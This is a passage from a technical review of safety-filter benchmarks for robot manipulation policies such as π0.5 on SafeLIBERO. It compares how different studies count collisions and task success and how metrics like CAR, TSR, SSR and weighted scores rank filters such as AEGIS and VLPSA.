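| AEGIS | Hand | Designated obstacle | 70.87% | 51.06% |
| AEGIS with a newer image model, SAM3 | Hand | Designated obstacle | 72.94% | 55.56% |
| The SAM3 version for the whole scene | Hand | All eligible objects | 82.75% | 46.25% |
| WBAG, hand only | Hand and grasped object | All eligible objects | 68.40% | 46.96% |
| WBAG without the grasped object | Whole arm | All eligible objects | 77.50% | 46.31% |
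| WBAG | Whole arm and grasped object | All eligible objects | 97.38% | 59.38% |

Two of these overall results don't match the averages of the four suite results in the same table. Without a filter, the overall figure is 21.25% safe episodes, but the suites average 23.3%. For the hand-only version of WBAG, the overall figure is 68.40%, but the suites average 66.9%. The results for AEGIS and the full WBAG filter are consistent, and the discrepancies are too small to affect the comparison.

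The scene-wide rule may affect the score even though AEGIS's 70.87% is close to the 68.9% that Hu and colleagues reported. The higher threshold can only raise the score, which could offset any drop from monitoring more objects. Zhen and colleagues also took the obstacle's identity from the simulator, so AEGIS could not guard the wrong object.

These effects don't cancel in every suite. Compared with Hu and colleagues' results, AEGIS scores 5 to 8 points higher in the Spatial, Goal and Long suites, but in the Object suite it scores 59.5% instead of 71.3%. The unfiltered policy's Object score rose from 18.0% to 29.5%, so the scenes didn't simply become harder. AEGIS probably scores lower there because it steers the hand away from the one obstacle it guards and into groceries that the original test ignores. Zhen and colleagues show one AEGIS episode in which the robot picks up an object unrelated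 to the task.

The scene-wide rule also suits WBAG better than AEGIS. WBAG guards the arm against essentially the same objects that the test monitors, and it uses simulator data to identify the exempt ones. AEGIS guards against only one object, but the test penalizes it for hitting others too. Extending the intermediate SAM3 version from one obstacle to the whole scene raised its score by 9.8 points, from 72.94% to 82.75%. The full WBAG filter scored another 14.6 points higher, so broader coverage explains about 40% of its lead over the one-obstacle SAM3 version. The rest presumably comes from WBAG's more accurate model of the arm, the grasped object and the obstacles. This split is rough, because in the Goal suite the wider coverage lowered the score from 86.25% to 77.25%.

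Zhen and colleagues applied the scene-wide rule to all their configurations and didn't also report a count under the original rule. WBAG's 97.38% and VLPSA's 91.2% therefore come from different tests, and the 6-point gap between them doesn't show which filter avoids more collisions.

### AEGIS under different rules

Four research groups have measured both π0.5 and AEGIS on the original SafeLIBERO scenes. These are their collision rates with the full action space. Zhen and colleagues' unfiltered rate is the average of the four suites.

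| Measured by | What counts as a collision | π0.5 | AEGIS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Obstacle moves by more than 1 mm | 82.9% | 31.1% | 62% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Obstacle moves by more than 1 mm | 83.4% | 30.8% | 63% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Visible surfaces overlap, or obstacle moves without contact | 76.9% | 27.0% | 65% |
| Zhen and colleagues | Any eligible object moves by more than 10 mm | 76.7% | 29.1% | 62% |

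The first row assumes that Hu and colleagues used the test they published. The groups also differ in other ways, such as how AEGIS learns which object is the obstacle, so the close agreement in the last column may be partly luck. The main result still holds under every rule, with π0.5 causing a collision in more than three quarters of episodes and AEGIS preventing a little over 60% of those collisions.

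Results for the newer filters depend more on the rule for counting collisions. Requiring contact halved the count for Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter but reduced the unfiltered policy's by only 18%, and Wilkinson and colleagues' check on visible surfaces had a similarly uneven effect. A weak policy mostly causes collisions that any test would register. A good filter prevents those, leaving mostly grazes, small shifts and disturbances of uncertain origin, on which the tests disagree. The choice of test therefore matters most when researchers compare two good filters or claim that one has nearly eliminated collisions.

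To support such claims, researchers need to recount collisions in the same episodes under more than one rule. This takes little extra work if they save every object's largest displacement and the list of contacts while the robot runs. Agarwal and Raghunathan had to replay the recorded actions to get their 10 mm figures afterward. Researchers can't do a recount from a log that contains only "collision" or "no collision".

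## What counts as completing the task

SafeLIBERO's success rates depend on LIBERO's goal conditions, on the time limit and on how often the policy gets a new picture.

### A goal condition in detail

One of the Long tasks in *SafeLIBERO Benchmark* is "put both the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in the basket". The goal has two parts, In(alphabet soup, basket) and In(tomato sauce, basket). *WorldFailBench* (2026), which uses episodes of the same LIBERO task, requires both parts to be true at the same moment. If the robot knocks the soup out while adding the sauce, it has to put the soup back.

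In RoboVerse's reconstruction of LIBERO's checks, an object counts as "in" the basket if its position lies within an invisible box marking the basket's interior, with 1 cm of slack at the bottom. A drawer counts as open if its joint position is within one range and closed if it is within another. There is a gap between the two ranges, so a half-open drawer can count as neither.

These tests don't involve the gripper, so the sauce can count as in the basket while the robot is still holding it or while it is falling toward the bottom. In SafeLIBERO's demonstration script, the episode ends at the first control step that meets the goal. RLinf's *LIBERO Evaluation*, a guide to running the original benchmark, likewise counts an attempt as a success if it meets the goal at least once. The result doesn't change if the falling sauce tips over the basket half a second later. A collision test inside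 the demonstration script's loop also stops at success, so it misses anything the arm hits while withdrawing.

The goal condition also leaves out the robot's route, how hard it puts an object down, and the state of everything else on the table. These omissions matter because a robot can behave unsafely and still complete the task. In tasks that involve plating and serving food, *SafeManip* found more exposure to unsafe states in successful episodes than in episodes overall, apparently because the robot reached the goal through unsafe contact. Some benchmarks therefore make safety part of the definition of success.

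Even researchers who use SafeLIBERO don't all apply the same success test. Wilkinson and colleagues adjusted the test's parameters to better match what a person would call a completed task. They found that π0.5 succeeded in 49.1% of episodes and AEGIS in 68.1%, a gain of 19 points, compared with 9.7 points in Hu and colleagues' results. The new success test may explain part of the difference, but they also ran the controllers at a higher rate and gave AEGIS the correct obstacle.

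### Slow episodes and the time limit

SafeLIBERO adds an obstacle to every scene, but its limits of 300 and 550 control steps leave little extra time for avoiding it. Hugging Face's *LIBERO-plus*, a manual page for a more varied version of LIBERO, lists limits of 280 steps for the Spatial and Object suites, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long. Compared with those limits, SafeLIBERO gives the robot one extra second in Spatial and Object, 1.5 extra seconds in Long and no extra time in Goal.

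A robot can fail under these limits just by moving slowly. Hu and colleagues' averages imply that π0.5 takes about 167 steps to complete an Object task when it succeeds. If it followed the same path at half speed, the average successful episode would take about 334 steps and count as a failure. The success rate would not distinguish that episode from one in which the robot never found the milk.

AEGIS's braking adds little time by itself. In a straight approach along one axis, it slows the hand only over the last 2 cm, and the gap shrinks to 1 mm in about 6 steps instead of 2. Detours and repeated attempts probably account for most of the delay.

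No published study appears to have given a filtered policy more time, so it is unclear how many of AEGIS's failed episodes were close to finishing. Its successful Object episodes take about 182 of the 300 allowed steps on average, which suggests that the limit is usually generous, but this average excludes the episodes that ran out of time. More time also wouldn't help a robot that is stuck, as in the episodes Wilkinson and colleagues saw where the policy kept trying to pick up an object that their filter wouldn't let it touch.

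Other researchers have used longer time limits for unfiltered robots. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tests general-purpose AI models on the ten LIBERO Long tasks and allows them 900 control steps, or 45 seconds, instead of the usual 520.

A longer run also shows what would have happened under a shorter limit, because the log records when the robot succeeded. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), which studies AI agents that learn reusable robot skills, reports the share of tasks completed in the first attempt, within 30 minutes, and by the end of a run of up to four hours. A similar test of safety filters, with success rates at 300, 600 and 900 steps, would show how many episodes only needed more time and how many still failed at 900 steps.

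### Two ways to average time

ETS, the average episode length, can be the same for very different policies. Suppose a policy succeeds in half of its episodes, taking 100 steps each time, and runs to the limit of 300 steps in the rest. Its ETS is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 300 = 200

A policy that succeeds in 80% of its episodes but takes 175 steps each time has the same ETS:

0.8 × 175 + 0.2 × 300 = 200

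The shared score of 200 hides a 30-point difference in success and a 75-step difference in speed.

This explains why two studies seem to disagree about whether AEGIS slows the robot down. In the full action space, Hu and colleagues report an ETS of 257.6 with AEGIS and 260.8 without it, so the filter appears to save a little time. Wilkinson and colleagues average only the successful episodes and find that the robot takes longer with AEGIS, at 177.8 steps compared with 160.6 without it.

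Removing the timeouts from Hu and colleagues' figures resolves the conflict. The table shows the average number of steps in a successful episode. The Hu columns come from the ETS formula given earlier.

| Suite | π0.5, Hu | AEGIS, Hu | π0.5, Wilkinson | AEGIS, Wilkinson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 131 | 147 | 120 | 133 |
| Goal | 133 | 139 | 117 | 135 |
| Object | 167 | 182 | 143 | 170 |
| Long | 312 | 345 | 298 | 344 |

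The step counts aren't directly comparable because the two studies use different success tests and control rates. But AEGIS is slower in all four suites in both studies.

The same figures show why AEGIS's ETS is still slightly lower than π0.5's. With its own success rates but π0.5's speed in successful episodes, AEGIS would have had an ETS of about 247, or 14 steps lower than π0.5's. Its successful episodes were slower, which offset about 10 of those steps.

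Leaving out failures creates a different problem, because each policy's average step count then covers a different set of episodes. In Wilkinson and colleagues' runs, π0.5 succeeded in about 790 of 1,600 episodes and AEGIS in about 1,090. The additional episodes may be harder and slower, which would raise AEGIS's average. The mix of suites has the opposite effect, because long tasks make up only 17% of AEGIS's successes but 20% of π0.5's. If all four suites had equal weight, AEGIS would average 26 more steps than π0.5 instead of 17.

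A policy can also look fast because it fails at the harder tasks, since the step count covers only successful episodes. In the Object suite, Wilkinson and colleagues' own filter, VLPSA, needed 149 steps per success and AEGIS needed 170. But VLPSA completed only 39% of the episodes, compared with 68% for AEGIS. VLPSA may have chosen quicker routes or completed mainly the tasks that were quick anyway.

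The fairest comparison of speed would use only the episodes that both policies complete. SafeLIBERO's stored starting states make this possible, but neither published average is limited to those episodes.

Success rates and execution times can still be informative together. The method in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* succeeded in 81.6% of episodes, compared with 68.1% for AEGIS, but its main drawback was longer execution time. If that time includes timeouts, as ETS does, the method's successful episodes must be considerably slower than AEGIS's, because its higher success rate would otherwise have lowered the average.

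### Actions per model call

Success also depends on how many actions the robot carries out before the model gets a new picture. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) varied this number for six VLA models and kept the models, instructions and time limits the same. They ran each model from LIBERO's 50 standard starting states per task, using its default number of actions as well as 5, 10 and 25 where the model allowed it.

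Five of the six models, including π0.5, run 50 actions per picture by default, so the robot moves for 2.5 seconds based on one picture. Reducing this to 10 actions improved all five models in every suite, by 3.4 to 23.8 points. The exact number mattered less once it was well below 50, and success with 5, 10 and 25 actions differed by at most 8 points.

No single number of actions per call is best for every model and robot. The sixth model, X-VLA, has a default of 30. In the Long suite, its success rate fell from 91.0% to 58.2% when the robot carried out only 5 actions per call, while the other five models did better with 5 than with their defaults. In SimplerEnv, a different simulator, a version of X-VLA had a success rate of 0% with 5 actions and 94% with 30.

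In the Object suite, Ide and colleagues also tested five of the models with the target moved 4 to 12 cm from its usual place. Moving an object can make a task impossible, so they kept only positions where another VLA model succeeded at least 75% of the time.

| Model | Usual position, default setting | Usual position, 10 actions | Moved target, default setting | Moved target, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
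| π0 | 70.5% | 87.3% | 8.6% | 12.9% |
| π0.5 | 85.7% | 98.2% | 40.2% | 89.5% |
| SmolVLA | 74.8% | 94.3% | 13.3% | 36.9% |
| SmolVLA trained on LIBERO-Plus | 87.2% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 61.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.0% | 97.8% | 22.3% | 22.1% |

With the target in its usual place, switching from 50 actions per call to 10 raises π0.5's success rate by 12.5 points, more than the 9.7 points that AEGIS added to its success rate on SafeLIBERO. If a research group tests its filter with 10 actions per call and copies the unfiltered baseline from a study that used 50, the setting could account for the whole gain. Rankings are more stable than success rates. The same switch didn't reverse any of the 40 comparisons that Ide and colleagues made between the five models with a default of 50.

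The number of actions per call may matter even more with a safety filter. A filter can correct each action separately, but the model generated the rest of the batch for the original path. After a correction, the robot carries out the remaining actions from a position off that path, and with 50 actions per call this can continue for more than two seconds. Hu and colleagues list the control rate and time limits among their settings, but not the number of actions per call.

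Tuning the number of actions per call further seems to raise the completion rate only slightly. In *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026), π0.5 completed 97.4% of LIBERO episodes with a fixed 10 actions per call and 98.0% with a method that adjusts the number during the episode.

### Memorized layouts

The benchmark paper *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) argues that LIBERO's training and test scenes are so similar that policies can memorize a few standard motions and replay them. It includes SafeLIBERO among the extensions that mostly vary one kind of condition at a time, so SafeLIBERO doesn't show how a policy copes when several conditions change together.

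A small model can score high on LIBERO without being able to read instructions. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a 90-million-parameter model that receives a task number instead. It completed 99.0% of Spatial episodes, 100% of Object, 98.8% of Goal and 92.4% of Long. Jiang and colleagues note that this doesn't mean other high-scoring policies lack broader skills.

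A robot can complete at least one LIBERO task using only a memorized position. In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues tested a simple controller that reached for the average position of the alphabet soup without using camera images. It succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts. When they varied the soup's position across the full five-centimeter square in LIBERO's task definition, it succeeded in only 10 of 30. With the true position as input, the same controller succeeded in all 30. They didn't show that any trained policy relies on this shortcut.

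Jiang and colleagues generated new starting states for LIBERO and ran 10,000 episodes with each of three trained policies. Success changed by less than one point, and for π0.5 it fell by only 0.14 points, so these policies clearly haven't just memorized the 50 stored arrangements. But the new states came from LIBERO's own generator, which varies positions only slightly. When Ide and colleagues moved the target farther, every model did worse. With 10 actions per call, X-VLA lost about 76 points and π0.5 only 9.

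Additional training can make a model more dependent on familiar positions without changing its standard score. After Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on one task, it still succeeded in every episode from the standard starting states, but its success rate when the target was moved fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

Two earlier benchmarks tested wider changes. According to Ide and colleagues, LIBERO-PRO (2025) reported a near collapse in success when objects moved. They limited their own test to solvable positions to rule out impossible tasks as an explanation. LIBERO-Plus changes the layout, camera, lighting and four other conditions, one at a time. In *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, π0.5 succeeded in 84.7% of LIBERO-Plus episodes overall, but in only 60.7% of those with a changed camera view.

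LIBERO-Plus scores can also be misleading. The software adds technical parameters to the text of most instructions, and this unfamiliar text causes some of the failures that seem to come from an unfamiliar scene. When Ide and colleagues removed the added text, the success rates of the two SmolVLA models rose by up to 51.7 points, while those of the other eight models they tested changed by at most 8.2.

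### Adding an obstacle

A memorized motion could produce the pattern SafeLIBERO shows for π0.5. If the target is where the policy expects it, the arm follows its usual route, hits the obstacle and often still finishes the task. But a policy that locates the target correctly in every image and never learned to avoid obstacles would produce the same pattern. This second explanation is more likely for π0.5 because it does relatively well when targets are moved.

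The drop in success from LIBERO to SafeLIBERO has at least two possible causes, because the obstacle both blocks the robot and changes the camera images. LIBERO-Plus gives a rough idea of how much the image changes matter. When it moves the target or adds distracting objects, π0.5 still succeeds in 85.2% of episodes, compared with 57.8% in SafeLIBERO. This suggests that physical obstruction causes much of the drop, although the two benchmarks use different tasks.

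Researchers could separate the two causes in a simulator by making the obstacle visible but not solid, so that the arm passes through it. Any remaining drop in success would then come from the changed images.

Memorization also makes it harder to generalize results from one policy to another. A filter that diverts the hand can move it into positions unfamiliar to the policy, which must then still reach the target. X-VLA might do this much less reliably than π0.5, even though their LIBERO scores are almost the same. AEGIS raised task success with π0.5, but it could therefore lower it with X-VLA.

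## Combining safety and success in one result

Each SafeLIBERO episode is scored on whether the robot avoided hitting the obstacle and whether it completed the task. Hu and colleagues average these results separately, as the collision avoidance rate (CAR) and the task success rate (TSR). Neither rate shows how often the robot did both in the same episode, which is what anyone who wants to use the robot most needs to know.

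### Four outcomes

Two tests with two results each give four possible outcomes.

| | Task completed | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| **No collision** | Safe success | Safe failure |
| **Collision** | Unsafe success | Unsafe failure |

SS, US, SF and UF are the percentages of all episodes with each outcome. They add up to 100, and the usual measures can be calculated from them.

| Measure | Formula |
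|---|---|
| CAR | SS + SF |
| TSR | SS + US |
| Safe success rate (SSR) | SS |
| Unsafe success rate | US = TSR − SSR |
| Unsafe share of successes | US ÷ (SS + US) = (TSR − SSR) ÷ TSR |

Readers can therefore calculate the rates of all four outcomes from a paper that reports CAR, TSR and SSR. The safe failure rate is CAR − SSR, and the unsafe failure rate is what remains after subtracting the other three rates from 100%.

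The unsafe success rate divides unsafe successes by all episodes, while the unsafe share of successes divides them by successful episodes only. A figure quoted as "percent unsafe" could be either. Fan and colleagues give both for RoboCasa-365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. The policy GR00T-N1.5 had an unsafe success rate of 26.3%, but because it completed fewer than half of its episodes, 55.8% of its successes were unsafe.

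### What CAR and TSR leave open

In the full action space, AEGIS had a CAR of 68.9% and a TSR of 67.5%. Its SSR can't be higher than 67.5%, because every safe success is also a success. It can't be lower than 36.4% either. The robot hit the obstacle in 31.1% of episodes, and even if all of those episodes were successes, 67.5 − 31.1 = 36.4% would remain. In general,

max(0, CAR + TSR − 100) ≤ SSR ≤ min(CAR, TSR)

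The gap between the lowest and highest possible SSR equals the smallest of CAR, 100 − CAR, TSR and 100 − TSR. The gap is therefore small only when CAR or TSR is close to 0 or 100%. If both are 50%, the SSR could be anything from 0 to 50%.

More detailed results narrow the range of possible SSRs. Calculating the limits for each of the four suites and then averaging them lowers AEGIS's maximum SSR from 67.5% to 65.5%, while the minimum stays at 36.4%. Results for a single scenario can narrow the range much further. In the translation-only test with the bowl and the plate at Level I, AEGIS avoided the obstacle in 49 of 50 episodes and completed the task in 40, so either 39 or 40 episodes were safe successes.

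Multiplying CAR by TSR gives a rough estimate of SSR, 46.5% for AEGIS. The estimate is usually too low because episodes without a collision tend to succeed more often; it would be right if collisions and failures were unrelated. Three groups that reran AEGIS and measured SSR directly got 49.8%, 51.1% and 54.4%, although they used different collision and success tests.

A method that leads on both CAR and TSR may still not lead on SSR. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* reports a CAR of 82.8% and a TSR of 81.6% for its own method, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. Given these figures, SSR could be anywhere from 64.4% to 81.6% for the new method and from 46.0% to 68.1% for AEGIS. The new method probably has the higher SSR, but the ranges overlap, and SSR isn't among the metrics listed for the comparison.

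Sometimes the limits alone show which system did better. In Hu and colleagues' results, π0.5 without a filter had a CAR of 17.1%, so its SSR was at most 17.1%. AEGIS's SSR was at least 36.4%, an improvement of at least 19 percentage points. Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested their filter on a small physical arm, but published only separate counts of contacts and completed tasks. With the filter, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes and completed the task in 11, so between 8 and 11 episodes were safe successes. Without it, the arm touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 episodes and completed the task in 13, so between 2 and 5 were safe successes. Even in the worst case, the arm had more safe successes with the filter than without it, though 16 episodes is a small sample.

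The same limits can expose mistakes. A CAR of 70%, a TSR of 60% and an SSR of 25% can't all describe the same episodes, because the SSR would have to be at least 30%. All 224 task-level results in *SafeDojo* pass this check, as do the results from Wilkinson and colleagues and from Park and colleagues. Passing doesn't prove the figures are correct. The check also needs all three numbers, so it couldn't have caught the incorrect average CAR for OpenVLA-OFT in Hu and colleagues' table.

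### One set of results rebuilt

Agarwal and Raghunathan report the collision rate, TSR and SSR for all 1,600 original SafeLIBERO episodes, which is enough to calculate exactly how often each of the four outcomes occurred. The table compares π0.5 alone with π0.5 plus a version of their filter that protects the hand, wrist and forearm and estimates the obstacle's position only once, at the start.

| Outcome | Without a filter | With the filter | Change in episodes |
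|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 241 (15.06%) | 846 (52.88%) | +605 |
| Unsafe success | 719 (44.94%) | 140 (8.75%) | −579 |
| Safe failure | 24 (1.50%) | 351 (21.94%) | +327 |
| Unsafe failure | 616 (38.50%) | 263 (16.44%) | −353 |

The filter cut the share of successes that involved a collision from three quarters to one in seven. This improvement barely shows in the TSR, which rose only from 60.00% to 61.62%, or by 26 episodes.

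The failures changed just as much. Without a filter, the robot hit the obstacle in 616 of its 640 failed episodes. With the filter, it failed 614 times but avoided the obstacle in 351 of those episodes. For a robot working among glassware, whether a failure involves a collision could matter more than the TSR.

These totals don't show what happened to any particular episode. The filter may not have turned unsafe successes into safe ones, even though the first fell by 579 and the second rose by 605. All 605 additional safe successes could, arithmetically, have come from episodes that ended in unsafe failure without the filter, while many of the old unsafe successes became failures. A table comparing each episode with and without the filter would show what changed, but the published results don't include one.

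The table also shows when a common shortcut for estimating SSR, subtracting the collision rate from the success rate, goes wrong. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), which trains policies to reach a goal past pillars, uses this shortcut. The result is the lower limit from the formula above, which equals the true SSR only if every collision happens in a successful episode. That is nearly true in the pillar task because hitting a pillar doesn't end the episode and the robot's hand usually reaches the goal anyway. Unsafe failures make up at most 2.7% of episodes for any group of policies. On SafeLIBERO, the same subtraction gives π0.5 an SSR of 60.00 − 83.44 = −23.44%, when the true value is 15.06%. The error always equals the unsafe failure rate, here 38.50%.

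### Testing the measures on bad robots

One way to judge a measure is to work out how it would score robots nobody would want. Four such imaginary robots are enough to find a weakness in every measure.

| Robot | CAR | TSR | SSR | Unsafe success rate | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| Always succeeds and always collides | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
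| Succeeds safely in 20% of episodes, collides and fails in the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Succeeds safely in 20% of episodes, fails without a collision in the rest | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

A robot that never moves gets a perfect CAR. Real results can come close to this. In *SafeDojo*'s tests, OpenVLA-OFT with AEGIS never touched the obstacle in a Level I task with a mug and a box of pudding, so its CAR was 100%, but it also never completed the task. The average episode length was exactly 500 steps, which means that every episode ran out of time. (Some other methods averaged more than 500 steps in the same suite, so AEGIS seems to have had a shorter time limit.)

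The pattern was less extreme but still present over all 16 Level I tasks, where AEGIS had the highest CAR of the seven methods in *SafeDojo*, 81.5%, and the lowest SSR, 28.5%. More than half of its episodes were safe failures. The main results table in *SafeDojo* lists TSR and SSR but not CAR, so AEGIS looks like the worst method there, though it would look like the best in a table that listed only CAR.

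TSR has the opposite weakness, because a robot that always collides can still score 100%. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, success stays close to 100% even for a policy that collides in 80% of episodes.

A robot can have a low unsafe success rate because it often fails. If it collides in 80% of episodes and fails the task every time it collides, its unsafe success rate is zero, because the metric counts only violations in successful episodes. Among the 18 policies Fan and colleagues ran on LIBERO, OpenVLA-7B had the lowest unsafe success rate, 10.8%, partly because many of its violations happened in failed episodes. In the Object suite, its unsafe success rate was zero, yet it broke a safety rule in 14.5% of episodes.

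Dividing by the number of successes doesn't solve this, because the unsafe share of successes also ignores failed episodes. That share is also unreliable when successes are rare. In one of *SafeDojo*'s Level I tasks, AEGIS succeeded in 1 of 50 episodes and hit the obstacle in that episode, so 100% of its successes were unsafe. One more collision-free success would have lowered the figure to 50%.

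SSR does best in this test. The robot that never moves and the one that always collides both score zero, and a robot can raise its score only by completing more tasks without a collision. Park and colleagues make SSR their primary metric because it "jointly captures the safety/competence trade-off". But the last two robots in the table have the same SSR, even though one collides in 80% of episodes and the other never does.

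Researchers can also check for robots that seem safe because they do nothing. Fan and colleagues counted the safe failures in which the simulator never recorded any external contact force on the robot. They found none in 70 of the 81 combinations of policy and task suite, and the highest share was 7.2%. Leaving out all episodes without contact changed the safety rate by at most 3.8 points, so standing still didn't explain the safety scores in their study. The check would miss a robot that touches its target once and then freezes, but it is easy to run on saved logs. SafeLIBERO's CAR has no such check.

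### A tie on SSR

Wilkinson and colleagues' comparison of AEGIS with their own filter, VLPSA, shows what SSR leaves out. AEGIS had an SSR of 54.4% and VLPSA 52.1%, each with a margin of error of 2.4 points, so the two filters are about equally good by this measure.

| Outcome | π0.5 without a filter | AEGIS | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |
| Unsafe success | 30.8% | 13.7% | 3.4% |
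| Safe failure | 4.8% | 18.6% | 39.1% |
| Unsafe failure | 46.1% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| **All collisions** | **76.9%** | **27.0%** | **8.8%** |

Both filters fall short of a safe success in a little under half of the episodes. For AEGIS, most of these episodes involve a collision, while for VLPSA more than four in five are safe failures, in which the robot neither touches the obstacle nor completes the task. The robot collides three times as often with AEGIS as with VLPSA, but SSR doesn't reflect this difference because it scores unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures all as zero.

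Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their filter, VLPSA, gives up unsafe successes and argue that this tradeoff is acceptable in many deployments. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what the robot might hit. VLPSA is clearly the better filter around full glasses, but if the obstacles are cardboard boxes, AEGIS's 13.7% of unsafe successes are mostly usable completions.

The overall tie also hides large differences between the methods within individual suites. AEGIS's SSR is 23.6 points higher than VLPSA's in the Goal suite and 16.8 points higher in the Object suite, while VLPSA leads by 24.2 points in the Long suite and 6.7 in the Spatial suite. Each suite has 400 episodes and so counts equally, which makes these differences nearly cancel. VLPSA would have won if the benchmark had included more Long tasks, and clearly lost if it had included more Goal tasks.

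The same thing can happen when researchers improve a single filter. When Agarwal and Raghunathan extended protection from the hand to the wrist and forearm, they prevented 98 collisions in 1,600 episodes, about a fifth of all collisions. This barely changed SSR, which rose by 21 episodes, from 51.56% to 52.88%, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. There were 85 fewer unsafe successes and 77 more safe failures.

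A higher SSR can also come with more collisions. On the Goal tasks at Level II, Park and colleagues' filter had an SSR of 52.0%, compared with 36.5% for a simpler filter that fixes the obstacle's position at the start. But its collision rate was also higher, at 41.0% of episodes compared with 36.0%. Its SSR was higher because it completed far more tasks (82.5% compared with 55.0%), though only some of the additional successes were safe. With 200 episodes per filter, the 5-point difference in collisions is only 10 episodes and could be chance, but the 15.5-point lead in SSR still doesn't mean that the filter made the robot safer.

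### Weighted scores

If no single rate is enough, one option is to combine them with a weight that expresses how bad a collision is:

score = TSR − w × collision rate

The weight w is the penalty for a collision, measured in completed tasks. Two collisions cancel out one completed task at w = 0.5, while a single collision cancels out ten completed tasks at w = 10.

TSR, CAR and SSR are themselves weighted scores, with weights that nobody chose on purpose. This is how much each of them credits an episode:

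| Measure | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CAR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SSR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TSR − w × collision rate | 1 | 1 − w | 0 | −w |

The weighted score is the only one of the four that can rank a safe failure above an unsafe one and also rank a robot that finishes tasks above one that does nothing. It breaks the tie between AEGIS and VLPSA, but which one scores higher depends on the weight.

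| Weight w | AEGIS | VLPSA | Robot that never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1 | 55.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 0 |
| 3 | −12.9 | 29.1 | 0 |
| 10 | −201.9 | −32.5 | 0 |

Per 100 episodes, VLPSA has 18.2 fewer collisions than AEGIS but completes 12.6 fewer tasks. The two scores are equal when w = 12.6 ÷ 18.2, or about 0.69. VLPSA is therefore the better choice if avoiding one collision matters more than completing about 0.7 tasks, and AEGIS is better otherwise.

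The last column matters as much as the comparison between the filters because it shows when each system scores lower than a robot that stays switched off. AEGIS does so once a collision outweighs about 2.5 completed tasks, VLPSA at about 6.3, and π0.5 without a filter at only 0.64. A broken glass could easily outweigh more than six completed tasks if each task only moves a bowl to a plate. By that standard, none of these systems is ready to use in scenes like SafeLIBERO's, which are meant to provoke collisions.

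A single collision weight applies the same penalty however hard the robot hits something, and whether it hits one object or five. It also gives failed episodes no penalty, although a person may have to finish the job. Adding a penalty f for each failed episode multiplies the break-even weight between two systems by 1 + f. If a failure subtracts as much as a success adds (f = 1), the collision penalty has to exceed about 1.4 completed tasks, instead of 0.7, for VLPSA to be the better choice.

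Weighting safety against success also causes problems in training. *SafeDojo* criticizes methods that reward a policy with r − λc, where r is progress on the task, c is a penalty for contact and λ is a fixed weight. The result is sensitive to λ, which someone has to pick by hand, and a policy that makes enough progress can earn a high reward while colliding more than its designers would accept.

*SafeDojo* instead sets a limit on the average predicted contact penalty and automatically raises the weight while the average is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below. The starting weight still matters. On one Level I task with a bowl and a plate, SSR was 58% when the weight started at 0.2 and 26% when it started at 0.6. Meeting the limit doesn't guarantee any particular collision rate in the benchmark, because the limit applies to a penalty that a neural network predicts in imagined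 video.

People can also use a limit instead of a weight to compare finished systems. They would set the highest collision rate they can accept, then choose the system with the highest TSR among those that meet it. With a limit of 30%, both AEGIS and VLPSA qualify, and AEGIS ranks first because it completes more tasks. With a limit of 15%, only VLPSA qualifies. A robot that never moves meets every limit but comes last on TSR. Many people would find a maximum collision rate easier to choose than a weight between collisions and completed tasks, but a tiny difference in collision rate can then decide whether a system qualifies. With a limit of 15%, a system that collides in 14.9% of episodes qualifies and one that collides in 15.1% doesn't, even if the second completes twice as many tasks.

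## When avoiding collisions costs success and when it helps

A safety filter can raise a robot's task success rate (TSR) or lower it, and often does both at once in different episodes. The overall rate depends on how often the robot succeeds in episodes with and without a collision:

TSR = CAR × s₀ + (1 − CAR) × s₁

Here CAR is the collision avoidance rate as a fraction, s₀ is the success rate among collision-free episodes and s₁ is the success rate among episodes with a collision. If s₀ is higher than s₁, preventing collisions should raise TSR. But a filter also changes the robot's path, which can lower s₀.

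The episode counts from Agarwal and Raghunathan's test on the original SafeLIBERO scenes show both effects.

| | π0.5 without a filter | π0.5 with their filter |
|---|---|---|
| CAR | 16.6% | 74.8% |
| Success without a collision (s₀) | 90.9% | 70.7% |
| Success with a collision (s₁) | 53.9% | 34.7% |
| TSR | 60.0% | 61.6% |

If s₀ and s₁ had stayed the same, the higher CAR would have raised TSR to about 82%. TSR reached only 61.6%, so nearly all of the potential gain was lost. The filter probably didn't cause the whole 20-point shortfall, because the few episodes in which π0.5 avoids collisions without the filter are likely to be the easiest.

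### How collisions make tasks fail

Hu and colleagues saw obstacles fall over and hide the target from the camera, especially in the Object suite at Level I, where the obstacle stands beside the item the robot has to pick up. *SafeDojo* adds that a collision can block the arm, loosen its grip or push the target away.

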